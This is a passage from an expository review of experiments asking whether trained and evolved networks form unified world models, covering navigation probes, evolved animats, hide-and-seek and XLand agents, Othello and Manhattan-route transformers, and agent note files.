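Vafidis and colleagues tested the theory on recurrent networks and transformers. They trained a probe on three quarters of a two-dimensional space and tested it on the remaining quarter. For recurrent networks, the probe explained about 96 per cent of the variation in the coordinates in that quarter. Probes did badly when there were fewer questions than coordinates and improved once the numbers were equal. In a space with two coordinates, adding noise during training also helped.

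But like the theorems about agents, this theorem doesn't require a shared map, because separate parts of a network could store the burrow's distances from the river and from the wall. It also doesn't cover predicting the results of actions. Vafidis and colleagues argue that the different questions must constrain the network at the same time, whereas an animal may feed in the morning and flee in the afternoon.

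### Separating movement, memory and variety

Three things could each encourage a network to form a map: moving through space, sensing so poorly that it has to remember, and doing a variety of tasks. Most of the navigation studies combine at least two of these, but some experiments vary one factor and keep others fixed.

| Experiment | What varied | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
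| Dorrell and Whittington's simulated codes | Whether movement had to update the code | Coding goal and limits on activity | Grids formed only with movement, when neurons were few |
| Wijmans and colleagues' memory limits | Number of past steps available | Navigation task and sensing | Agents without memory almost always failed |
| Park's cities | Number of tasks | Cities, network design and total training | Networks became more alike |
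| Vafidis and colleagues' classifiers | Number of questions, number of coordinates or noise | Type of task, with no movement | Coordinates became readable once there were enough questions |

Movement affects how a network represents position, but the networks of Park and of Vafidis and colleagues formed a shared representation without moving. Park's tasks all concerned places, but the hidden coordinates in the theorem could also stand for amounts of food and water.

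Movement and poor sensing are also not enough to make an agent map unfamiliar places. Wijmans and colleagues also trained blind agents in a single building, using coordinates that stayed the same on every trip. These agents learned nearly the shortest routes there (99 per cent efficiency) but failed every trial in new buildings. Variety of surroundings therefore matters too. It is different from variety of tasks, because the agents that succeeded in new buildings also had only one kind of task.

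The effect of poor sensing is still unclear because the comparison between blind and sighted agents changed several things at once. A cleaner experiment would train the same network in the same buildings and vary only how far it could see (0, 1 or 5 metres). If each agent learned both to make deliveries and to escape from a pursuer, researchers could use the one-changed-fact test to see whether finding a doorway closed during a delivery affected the agent's next escape.

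## Evolved agents, competition and open-ended worlds

Unlike ordinary training, simulated evolution can change which units in a network connect. Researchers can therefore use it to test whether a pressure such as poor senses or a penalty on connections makes the parts of a network more integrated.

### Simulated animals that catch falling blocks

In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) evolved simulated animals ("animats"), each controlled by eight units that are either on or off. Two units are sensors, two are motors, and up to four lie in between. An animat moves along the bottom of a grid while a block falls diagonally towards it, and it has to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Its sensors point upwards with a gap between them, so blocks of different sizes can look the same. The animat also can't tell from a single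 reading which way a block is moving.

Each animat's genome determined which units connected and how they responded. In every generation, the program tested 100 animats on 128 blocks each and gave the better ones more offspring, with random mutations. An animat that handled ten more blocks correctly than another had on average about 22 per cent more offspring. The team ran 50 lineages for 60,000 generations on each of four tasks.

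| Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Need for memory | Average final score | Integrated networks among the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Low | 94% | 6 of 13 with perfect scores |
| 1 | 2 | Medium | 94% | 16 of 22 with perfect scores |
| 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | Medium | 83% | The only one to reach a perfect score, which it later lost |
| 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | High | 80% | All 8 that scored above 90% |

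Tasks that needed more memory thus tended to produce more integrated networks. The team then repeated the easiest task with one sensor disabled, and the networks became about as integrated as in the hardest task. The blocks and rules were unchanged, so this is cleaner evidence about the effect of poor sensing than the comparison between blind and sighted navigation agents. Disabling a motor also increased integration, but making the sensors wrong 1 per cent of the time did not, on average.

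### Why integration is not a world model

The team measured integration with Φ (phi), a quantity from integrated information theory, a disputed theory of consciousness. They first calculated how the present state of each unit, or group of units, limited the states the network could have been in just before and could be in next. They then cut the network in two by replacing the signals from one part to the other with random noise, and measured how much those limits changed. Φ is the smallest change produced by any possible cut.

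If signals run from unit A to unit B and never back, Φ is zero, because blocking signals from B to A changes nothing. A positive Φ therefore requires feedback between units. A unit that stores a memory by feeding its output back to itself doesn't make Φ positive, because a single unit can't be cut in two. Seven lineages reached perfect scores on the easiest task with two such units and a Φ of zero.

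Φ can't show whether a network has a world model because the calculation uses only the network's own connections and states. A ring of units that passed a signal around could have a positive Φ while storing nothing about blocks. An animat that recorded a block's size in one self-connected unit and its direction in another could have a Φ of zero. Φ also doesn't measure anatomical centralization or central control, since units that feed back to one another could be spread through the body, as in a nerve net.

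The result also depends on the limit of four units between the sensors and motors. Albantakis and colleagues accept that an animat with enough units and enough time could solve any of these tasks with a Φ of zero. Integration helped because the same number of units can perform more functions when they influence one another. Like Barron and colleagues' argument for hubs, this is an argument about economy, but it concerns units instead of wiring.

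Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, used a measure that comes closer to a world model:

R = I(E : M | S)

R is the information that the internal units (M) carry about the environment (E) beyond what the sensors (S) show at that moment. Suppose a block is equally likely to be moving left or right and the sensors are blank. A memory unit that always matches the direction gives an R of 1 bit, and one that matches it 90 per cent of the time gives about 0.53 bits. A camera that stores only its current image has an R of zero.

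In a similar block-catching task, R rose over 10,000 generations both in networks of logic gates and in networks of more conventional artificial neurons. The logic-gate networks ended with higher R and better task scores, but the two kinds were almost equal on a simpler measure of integration. Networks can therefore be about equally integrated and still differ in how much they record about their surroundings.

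Even R doesn't establish that an animat has a world model. Both kinds of network carried more information about the environment's state two steps earlier than about its present state, which suggests memory more than prediction. Each animat also had only one task, so R couldn't show whether different behaviours drew on the same stored information.

In a follow-up, *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, Albantakis and Tononi (2015) added new block sizes to a task that animats had already mastered. When the new sizes fitted the old rules, integrated animats lost less of their score than modular ones and recovered faster. But the recovery happened over generations, through mutation and selection, so it doesn't show that an individual animat could pass the one-changed-fact test.

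### Networks that pay for connections

The animats evolved with no penalty for connections. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved networks with and without such a penalty. Each network received an eight-pixel image and had to detect whether the left and right halves both contained certain patterns. The penalty was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, and it affected selection only a quarter of the time, so accuracy mattered more.

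The team measured how far the connections formed separate clusters, or modules. Their measure, Q, is the share of connections that stay within modules minus the share expected by chance. If 90 per cent stay within modules and 50 per cent would by chance, Q is 0.4.

| Result after 25,000 generations | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
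| Separate modules for left and right | No runs | 56% of runs |
| Typical accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both halves" to "either half" | 65 | 3 |

The modular networks adapted quickly because the new task used the same two patterns. Evolution could keep the circuits that recognized them and change only how the network combined their outputs. Selection for accuracy alone did not favour modular networks, because many non-modular networks were just as accurate. Penalizing the number of connections, regardless of their length, had a similar effect.

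These results complicate the idea that animals evolved brains to save wiring. The penalty on connections did gather units into clusters, a little like ganglia, but it typically produced two of them, one for each half of the image. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that penalizing connections also led networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy. Selection for less wiring can thus produce several specialized clusters whose results are combined later, without one centre that does everything.

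The experiments on modularity and those on integration don't conflict, although the two properties may seem opposed. Clune and colleagues allowed signals to run only forwards, so Φ would have been zero in all their networks, modular or not. A network with feedback could have tightly connected clusters and still be integrated through a few links between them.

The experiments also do not show that penalizing connections discourages a shared world model. The left half of the image contained nothing that helped with the right half, so there was little to share. A better test would give a network two decisions that depend on the same hidden fact, such as whether a gap is open. Working out the fact once and sending the answer to both decisions might then need fewer connections than working it out twice.

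### A contest of hiders and seekers

Competition can make a task harder without changing its rules, because each side has to cope with the other's improvements. The best-known early demonstration is *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), in which Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. Hiders scored by staying out of the seekers' sight, and neither team earned a reward for using the objects.

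Six stages followed. Seekers first learned to chase hiders, and hiders then learned to build shelters out of boxes. Seekers responded by pushing ramps against the walls and climbing over. Hiders learned to put the ramps out of reach before the seekers could move. Seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to the shelter, which the simulated physics happened to allow. In the last stage, hiders locked every box in place before the search began.

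The sequence doesn't show that any player foresaw these moves, though a player with a good world model might have foreseen some of them. Seekers that rode boxes won more often, which lowered the rewards of hiders that left boxes unlocked. Reinforcement learning could then have strengthened box-locking without any hider predicting what a seeker would do with a box. Mugan and MacIver's simulated prey did predict their pursuer, but they used a ready-made model to do so.

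To test whether the players had also learned anything of general use, Baker and colleagues trained them further on five other tasks. The players did better than the comparison agents on three. If hide-and-seek had produced a general model of objects and space, it should have helped more consistently.

In one test, an agent had to keep count of objects that had moved out of sight. The team froze the players' networks at different points in their hide-and-seek training and tried to read the count from their memories. The count was easy to read during the chasing stage, but the networks later lost the ability to keep it, even as the players' strategies became more elaborate. The blind navigation agents' memories of detours faded in a similar way. In both cases, training preserved what the current task rewarded.

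### Do trained players predict their opponents?

A player with a model of its opponent can predict the opponent's moves instead of only reacting to them. Researchers could test for such a model with two seekers that look identical, one that always circles a box clockwise and one that always circles it anticlockwise. A hider with a model should learn which seeker it faces and choose its escape before the seeker starts to circle. If the model is unified, the hider should also use that knowledge when it sneaks out to fetch a ramp.

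Probes can help with part of this question. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) describes tests on simulated humanoids that had learned to play football in teams. The researchers tried to read 44 yes-or-no facts about the game from the agent's raw input with a simple probe, and from its memory with both a simple probe and a more powerful one.

Suppose the simple probe identifies a fact with 70 per cent accuracy from the input and 90 per cent from the memory. The network has made the fact easier to read, perhaps because it matters for play. If the more powerful probe reaches 98 per cent from the memory, the memory also contains information in a form that the simple probe can't use. All 44 facts concerned the present state of the game, so reading them shows what a player keeps track of but doesn't show whether it can predict an opponent's next move.

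Another difficulty is that a player may predict correctly and still choose badly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) separates knowledge from choice in a task without an opponent, in which the language model GPT-OSS-20B moves around a grid. The researchers used probes to decode the model's map of the grid, then judged its moves against that map instead of the real grid. A move into a wall may be reasonable if the model's map lacks that wall. Researchers could try to decode where a hider expects the seeker to go, then compare that prediction with the seeker's actual path and the hider's response.

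### Tasks that change with the learner

Hide-and-seek had one set of rules, so the players stopped facing new problems once neither team could improve. Open-ended training tries to avoid this by supplying a growing range of tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes how the AI laboratory DeepMind did this in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world.

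A program generates landscapes and places objects of three colours and four shapes in them. It builds goals from simple relations such as "near", "on", "holding" and "seeing". A single goal might be either to hold a purple sphere near a yellow one or to see an opponent who isn't holding the yellow one. Each game lasts 900 steps, and a player earns a point for every step on which its goal is satisfied. Each player can read only its own goal.

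Most random tasks teach an agent little because they are too easy or too hard. The program therefore compares the agent with a player that moves at random, over ten games each. With one of the team's example sets of thresholds, it trains the agent on a task only if the agent never scores above 450 and always beats the random player by more than 2 points, and the random player averages less than 5. The scores below are invented.

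| Task | Agent's scores | Random player's average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand near a cube in plain view | 500 to 800 | 3 | Reject as too easy |
| Carry two cubes past an opponent | 0 to 1 | 0 | Reject as too hard |
| Stay out of sight in a maze | 300 to 440 | 200 | Reject, because moving at random is enough |
| Put a cube on a high platform | 20 to 150 | 0 | Use for training |

In this adaptive curriculum, once the agent's scores on the platform task pass 450, the program drops the task in favour of harder ones. The thresholds also change, through a process that resembles natural selection. Several agents train side by side, and when one clearly outperforms another, the program replaces the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly alters the copy's thresholds. Each new generation of agents also learns from the best agent of the previous generation and plays against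 it.

In the first two generations, an agent that achieved its goal then had to undo it in the same landscape. For example, an agent that put a cube on a platform would next earn a reward for removing it. This pushed agents to explore. What an agent discovered while pursuing one goal, such as the position of a ramp, could also help with the opposite goal, and this kind of condition might favor a shared model.

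### How XLand's agents handled unseen tasks

Stooke and colleagues tested the agents on 11,746 tasks kept out of training and on 42 they had designed by hand. After two generations, an agent scored at least one point in 91 per cent of the test tasks. The final agent scored in every test task that people could solve. It could play versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, although capture the flag was not among its 700,000 training games.

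The breadth is impressive, but an agent would count as having scored even if it satisfied its goal on only one step out of 900. Richens and colleagues' theorem applies to agents that come within a fixed fraction of the best possible performance, so these results don't show that the agents must contain an accurate world model.

The agents' behaviour is also open to different explanations. When an agent didn't know how to achieve a goal, it often moved objects about until it recognized that the goal was satisfied. That takes memory and the ability to recognize success, but an agent that could predict the results of its actions would need less trial and error. Agents also tagged players who held an object relevant to the agents' own goal, whatever those players intended to do with it. Tagging removed a player from the game for a few seconds. This looks more like following a useful general rule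 than predicting what a particular opponent would do.

Stooke and colleagues examined both the network's behaviour and its internal representations. But the representations are weak evidence about what open-ended tasks produce on their own, because the engineers trained part of the network to output whether the relations in its goal were currently true, such as whether the purple sphere was near the yellow one. We would therefore expect to find those facts in the network's memory.

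The engineers also kept the goal out of the part of the network that stores what the agent has seen. Other parts received the goal and used it to select what they needed from that memory. One memory could therefore serve many goals, as a unified world model would, although an agent could have such a memory without predicting what any action will do. The engineers built in this sharing, whereas in Park's networks a shared arrangement of the cities formed without a component designed to produce it.

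### Harder worlds and better-matched opponents

Later work designed curricula that choose opponents and surroundings together. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, a method that looks for combinations with high regret, the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score. Suppose an agent's regret against a cautious opponent is 6 in both an open arena and a maze, while its regret against a fast opponent is 9 in the arena and 1 in the maze. The cautious opponent has the higher average regret, 6 compared with 5, but the agent has the most to learn from the fast opponent in the arena. A curriculum that chose opponents by average regret would miss that combination.

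MAESTRO keeps a separate collection of difficult environments for each opponent. As agents trained on laser tag, the method gave them arenas with more walls and more direct contact between players. It aimed to make agents robust to new arenas and opponents, which Samvelyan's comparisons measured by how well the agents played.

Samvelyan also searched for weaknesses in TiZero, a strong agent for simulated football, by repeatedly changing the positions of the players and the ball. The search found many situations in which TiZero did worse than other trained agents would have, including some involving the offside rule. An agent with a strong record in ordinary matches can therefore still have major weaknesses. It is unclear from these failures whether TiZero mispredicted the play or predicted it correctly and chose badly.

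*Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) puts several agents in a world where they must find food and water, make tools, fight enemies and build shelters to sleep in. This variety of needs is closer to an animal's than in most training environments, and one discovery, such as the location of a lake, could matter to several needs. But in the main version of the game, agents trained with a standard method earned less than 15 per cent of the possible reward after a billion steps.

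In a second version, three agents had different skills and had to trade. A warrior, for example, could make a stone sword only with stone from a miner. These results also concern scores and behaviour. The method that produced the most trading ended with the lowest reward by a small margin, so neither figure alone is a good guide to how well the agents could predict one another.

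## Does training on prediction give one model or many fragments?

The agents in XLand and Craftax had to find, build or avoid things. A language model learns mainly by predicting text, with no body to steer and no place to find its way around, so it tests whether prediction alone can produce a unified model. Engineers split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its error is

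error = −log₂ p

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If p is 1/2 the error is 1 bit, and if p is 1/4 it is 2 bits. The score depends only on the predictions. One model of the subject and a thousand unrelated rules of thumb earn the same score if they predict the same tokens.

It is hard to tell whether a network trained on ordinary text has learned one model or many fragments, because nobody has a complete description of the world the text describes. Researchers have therefore trained small networks on sequences from worlds they know exactly, such as board games and street maps.

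### The board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer only on lists of moves. The network had a token for each of the 60 squares that start empty, but no information about the rules or about which squares are neighbours.

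After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Remembering whole games can't explain this. When the team chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

The team then trained probes to read the board from the network's activity. A simple probe misread at least a fifth of the squares, but a more powerful one misread only 1.7 per cent. The powerful probe misread about 26 per cent in an untrained network, so it wasn't working out the board by itself.

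To test whether the network used this record, the team altered its activity until the probe's output for one disc switched to the opposite colour. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the edit had done nothing. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler form of the same record. Their probe looked for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty, and they could change the model's record of a square by adding a single list of numbers to the activity at each layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the experiment with seven families of language model and also found evidence that they represent the board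 internally.

### One board, many local rules

A network can have a single internal board and still update it piecemeal. A person learns one rule for flipping discs and applies it anywhere on the board. A 2024 analysis concluded that the Othello network instead used a large collection of rules, each for a few squares. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) cite one rule that applied only when a player had just taken A4 and both B4 and C4 were occupied. It marked B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

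The analysis was interim and could not rule out that the network also contained a compact general rule. Local rules may suit an eight-layer transformer because it can't work through the squares one after another, as a computer program would, and may do better checking many small patterns at once.

One finding concerns the network's record of the board, and the other concerns the local rules that all write to that record. The network uses the record to predict moves anywhere on the board, so it can use what it computes about square D4 in any prediction that depends on that square. But what it learns in training about flipping discs in one corner may not help it in another, since each corner may have its own rules.

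### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Legal moves are also weaker evidence of a world model than they seem. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a network that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, even though it has no record of the board.

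In their main experiment, they represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links and trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of real taxi rides. The training routes were the shortest ones for some networks, the shortest on maps with slightly altered distances for others, and random walks for the rest. All the networks gave valid directions for at least 96 per cent of new trips, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

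Vafa and colleagues next checked whether the networks treated two routes to the same place as equivalent. Two taxis at the same corner with the same destination can take the same onward routes, even if one came from the north and the other from the west. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the network trained on random wandering scored 0.50 and the other two scored 0.10 or less.

The team also drew the street map that the wandering network's directions implied. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors could not explain this, because when the team added errors at the same rate to directions from the true map, the resulting map was much closer to the true one.

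The weakness affected navigation when the network had to take detours. The network trained on shortest routes completed 99 per cent of its trips without detours, 69 per cent when the team replaced 1 per cent of turns with random legal ones, and 8 per cent when the team replaced 10 per cent.

### A good map that the network misread

Researchers concluded at the time that even the best of these networks was far from recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) partly overturned this conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers* by examining the inside of the networks. They found that the network trained on wandering routes had an accurate map but sometimes failed to track its position on it.

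The researchers found a pattern of activity for each intersection and confirmed that the network used it. In one test, they replaced the pattern for the taxi's true position with the pattern for another corner next to the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network produced the turn that led to the destination from the substituted corner. Patterns for random intersections produced that turn only 8 per cent of the time. The network also represented the direction of the destination. Without this representation, its turns were still legal, but it rarely reached distant places.

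The errors occurred because the patterns for thousands of intersections overlapped. When the signal for the true position weakened, the pattern for a different intersection could take over. This happened mostly on trips that had already lasted 60 turns and still had at least 20 to go, which were very rare in training. Many mix-ups did no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns had similar patterns, so a turn that was legal at the wrong intersection was usually legal at the right one too.

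When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal for the true position, the share of long trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Success on their hardest detour test rose only from 63 to 72 per cent.

The networks trained on shortest routes had no such hidden map. The table combines Vafa and colleagues' detour results with later measurements of what the networks contained.

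| Routes in training | Trips completed, no detours | 10% random detours | 75% random detours | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 8% | 0% | 13% |
| Nearly shortest | 96% | 3% | 0% | 17% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 100% | 74% | 99.6% |

The size of the gap in the last column depends on the method, since an earlier probe read the taxi's position correctly 91 per cent of the time even from the shortest-route network. But the detour results support the same conclusion. A driver who sees only efficient routes learns little about what lies beyond a wrong turn, while one who wanders sees every street from many directions.

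Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. A network trained on random games played almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed at once. But in both the route and Othello experiments, the random data were also far more plentiful. The network trained on random routes had 91 million of them, while the one trained on shortest routes had 2.9 million, so the experiments do not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

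The prediction target also matters. Beckmann and colleagues trained two networks of the same size on wandering routes. A probe could recover 82 per cent of the links between intersections from the network that predicted only the next turn, and 95 per cent from the one that also had to predict its own next internal state.

### Orbits without gravity

A network might have a good model of its training world and fail to apply it to anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be, but Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained their orbits and also applied to new problems. The law makes the force between a planet and its sun

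F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The team trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, even in systems it had not seen.

They then trained it a little more on a new task, predicting the force on each planet, and looked for the formula that best described its answers. They repeated this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a comparison network that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

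Many rules can fit a small amount of data, so the test uses the rule a network learns to reveal its assumptions, which the team calls its inductive bias. For Othello, the team randomly labeled every board position 0 or 1, trained a network on a few examples and examined its guesses for the rest. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same position, and often different labels to games that reach different ones.

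A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical positions alike, no better than an untrained transformer. Some other types of network improved with training. When researchers trained a network to draw the whole board, it often drew an incorrect board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Its training had rewarded it for telling positions apart only as far as it needed to predict the next move.

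The planetary test is harsher than it seems because the comparison network was given the planets' masses, while recording them would have done little to help a network trained on orbits. A light planet follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, but the force on it is proportional to its mass. This fits Nayebi's point that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. The lack of mass information doesn't explain why the network's formula changed from one sample to the next, so that change is better evidence that the network had no single rule to apply to the new task.

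Grouping positions by their next moves doesn't necessarily rule out a real map either. The network trained on random taxi routes grouped intersections by their legal turns and still distinguished nearly all of them.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues asked whether a network's output reveals anything about how orderly the network is inside. They used networks that take the coordinates of a point and return its colour, so running one over every point draws a picture. Each unit's activity can be drawn the same way, so researchers can see what every unit in the network does.

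One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred picture-drawing networks by choosing which pictures would have offspring. Mutations changed the networks' weights and added units and connections, and after many generations one drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted it into a standard layered form, gave a copy random weights and trained it in the ordinary way to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures looked identical.

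The bred network was orderly inside. Most of its units produced symmetrical shapes, and separate units corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one weight opened the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. The trained copy was a patchwork inside that became symmetrical only at the output, and changing any of its weights distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the bred network's structure unified and factored, because it stores each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the trained copy's structure fractured and entangled.

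They attribute the difference to the path each network took. Symmetry appeared early in the bred network's ancestry, then something like a face, and only later a skull, so the skull inherited a single mechanism for both sides. Ordinary training aimed at the finished picture from the start and learned the left and right sides separately. They argue that the method of mutation matters less, because earlier networks that evolved by the same method towards a fixed target picture ended up with far more units and connections than the originals.

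The experiment with networks that draw a skull shows that identical behaviour can come from one shared mechanism or from several duplicate ones. These networks have no world model in the sense that matters for an animal, because they do not predict the consequences of actions.

Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested the benefits of shared structure in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, using an experiment that resembles the one-changed-fact test. In a network that computes y = k|x|, a V shape whose two arms both depend on k, further training that steepens the right arm also steepens the left. In a network that stores the arms separately, the same training may leave the left arm unchanged or damage it. They trained networks back and forth between two slopes using only one arm, and the networks with shared structure preserved the other arm much better. The advantage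 disappeared if the new slope was too far from the old one.

### Objections to the skull experiment

A network can spread an orderly feature across many units, so that no single unit shows it. Kumar and colleagues may therefore have missed order in the copy. To address this objection, they examined combinations of units and changed weights in random directions, and the copy still looked disorderly.

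The comparison also favours the bred network. People chose its ancestors partly for their looks, and people like symmetry. An orderly network was already known to draw the target picture, and the trained copy learned from that picture alone. If a network had to draw thousands of skulls, learning symmetry once might be easier than learning each skull's two sides separately. Park's work on cities gives some support for this, since adding tasks made networks' internal arrangements more alike. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data could unify a network, but point out that data will always be scarce at the edge of human knowledge.

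Open-ended breeding may not be necessary for regular structure. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the skull study, kept ordinary training but added a second network that tried to compress the first one's activity. The first network scored better when its activity was easy to compress, and it developed more regular structure. On a task of division with remainders, a transformer trained this way needed about one-twelfth as much training before it could solve new problems. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that orderly structure also depends on how many layers and connections a network has, so the path of training is one cause among several.

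### A map from predicting the next view

In James Gornet and Matt Thomson's *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding* (2024), training on prediction produced a map. Their network received the views that an agent saw as it moved through a small virtual environment, and it learned to predict the next view. Nobody trained it to report positions, but according to *A 3D Isovist World Model* (2026), it developed an implicit map, and its internal activity was enough to work out where the agent was.

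Training to predict views rewards a network for keeping track of place in a way that training to predict legal turns does not. Two crossroads may allow the same turns but look different, so a network that confused them would predict the wrong view. The next view also depends on where the agent was and which way it went. Merker thinks a similar problem favoured a stable map in animals.

However, the environment was small and never changed, and the network had only one task. The result shows that prediction can yield a map of one place, but not that the network could record a newly blocked path or that the map could guide a second behaviour.

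### Language models in 2026

Many of the best-known failures of language models are now old. GPT-3, released in 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that it had separate arithmetic for separate subjects. GPT-4 got both right. Vafa and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved every puzzle they gave it about who sits where, but scored 0.21 out of 1 on recognizing when two different sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements. Those results date from 2024 and are weak evidence about current models.

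Better performance also doesn't prove that a model has become unified. GPT-4 might have learned one way of adding, or it might have learned many ways and seen enough examples to fill the gaps between them. We can't tell which from its outputs alone, as the bred skull and its copy show.

Researchers have run few tests on current models and have mostly applied this field's methods to small, purpose-built networks or to models that stronger ones have since replaced. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Michael Lepori and others, which found that language models can form a suitable representation from the text they are given and still fail to use it when a task requires it. The taxi network had a similar problem, so how reliably current models use an internal map may be a more important question than whether they have one.

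Whether a model uses a fact consistently also depends on how it receives the fact. If a user writes that a bridge has closed and then asks about a delivery and an ambulance, the model can consult that sentence for both questions. A fact learned through changes to the weights has no such shared location. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn that "B is A". However, Vafa and colleagues cite studies in which models combined hints scattered through their training data and applied the conclusion to new tasks. Models can therefore apply a fact learned in training to new uses, but not reliably.

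To test a 2026 model fairly, researchers could train it further on one changed fact in one kind of task, as Park did with Atlantis, and then measure its answers in many other kinds of task. Outsiders can rarely do this with the leading models, because their developers don't publish the weights.

### Maps and notes outside the network

Many language models now work as agents. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, the program that calls the model, runs its tools and keeps track of the state of the task. The harness can save notes or a map in a file and show them to the model later. *A 3D Isovist World Model* likewise keeps its map of a city in an explicit form that lasts and can be rewritten, instead of leaving it implicit in a network's activity.

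Suppose such an agent plans both deliveries and evacuations for an office building. On a delivery, it finds that a side door won't open from the street, and it saves this in a file. When a fire alarm sounds a week later, the harness shows it the note. The network's weights haven't changed, so the discovery affects the evacuation plan only because the agent saved it.

How much an agent can do with the note depends on its wording. "Avoid the side door" would keep people away from a door that might open from the inside, just as a forager that merely disliked the gap would avoid it even when it could drop down the ledge. An agent that reads "The side door doesn't open from the street" can work out that people may still be able to leave that way.

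In this example the world model belongs to the whole system. The network can predict what people can do with a door of this kind, but only the file records the state of this particular door, and the file makes no predictions. The system needs both to plan the evacuation correctly, so an engineer who tested only the network would miss part of the model.

An agent with a shared file of notes can still end up with two maps if the harness files notes by task and retrieves only those marked "evacuation", however unified the agent's network may be. An engineer can check for this by changing one line of the file and seeing which plans change, which is easier than doing the same in a brain or a set of weights. But engineers built the shared file, as they built the memory in XLand's agents, so if an agent passes the test because of its notes, that is not evidence that training on prediction unified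 its network.
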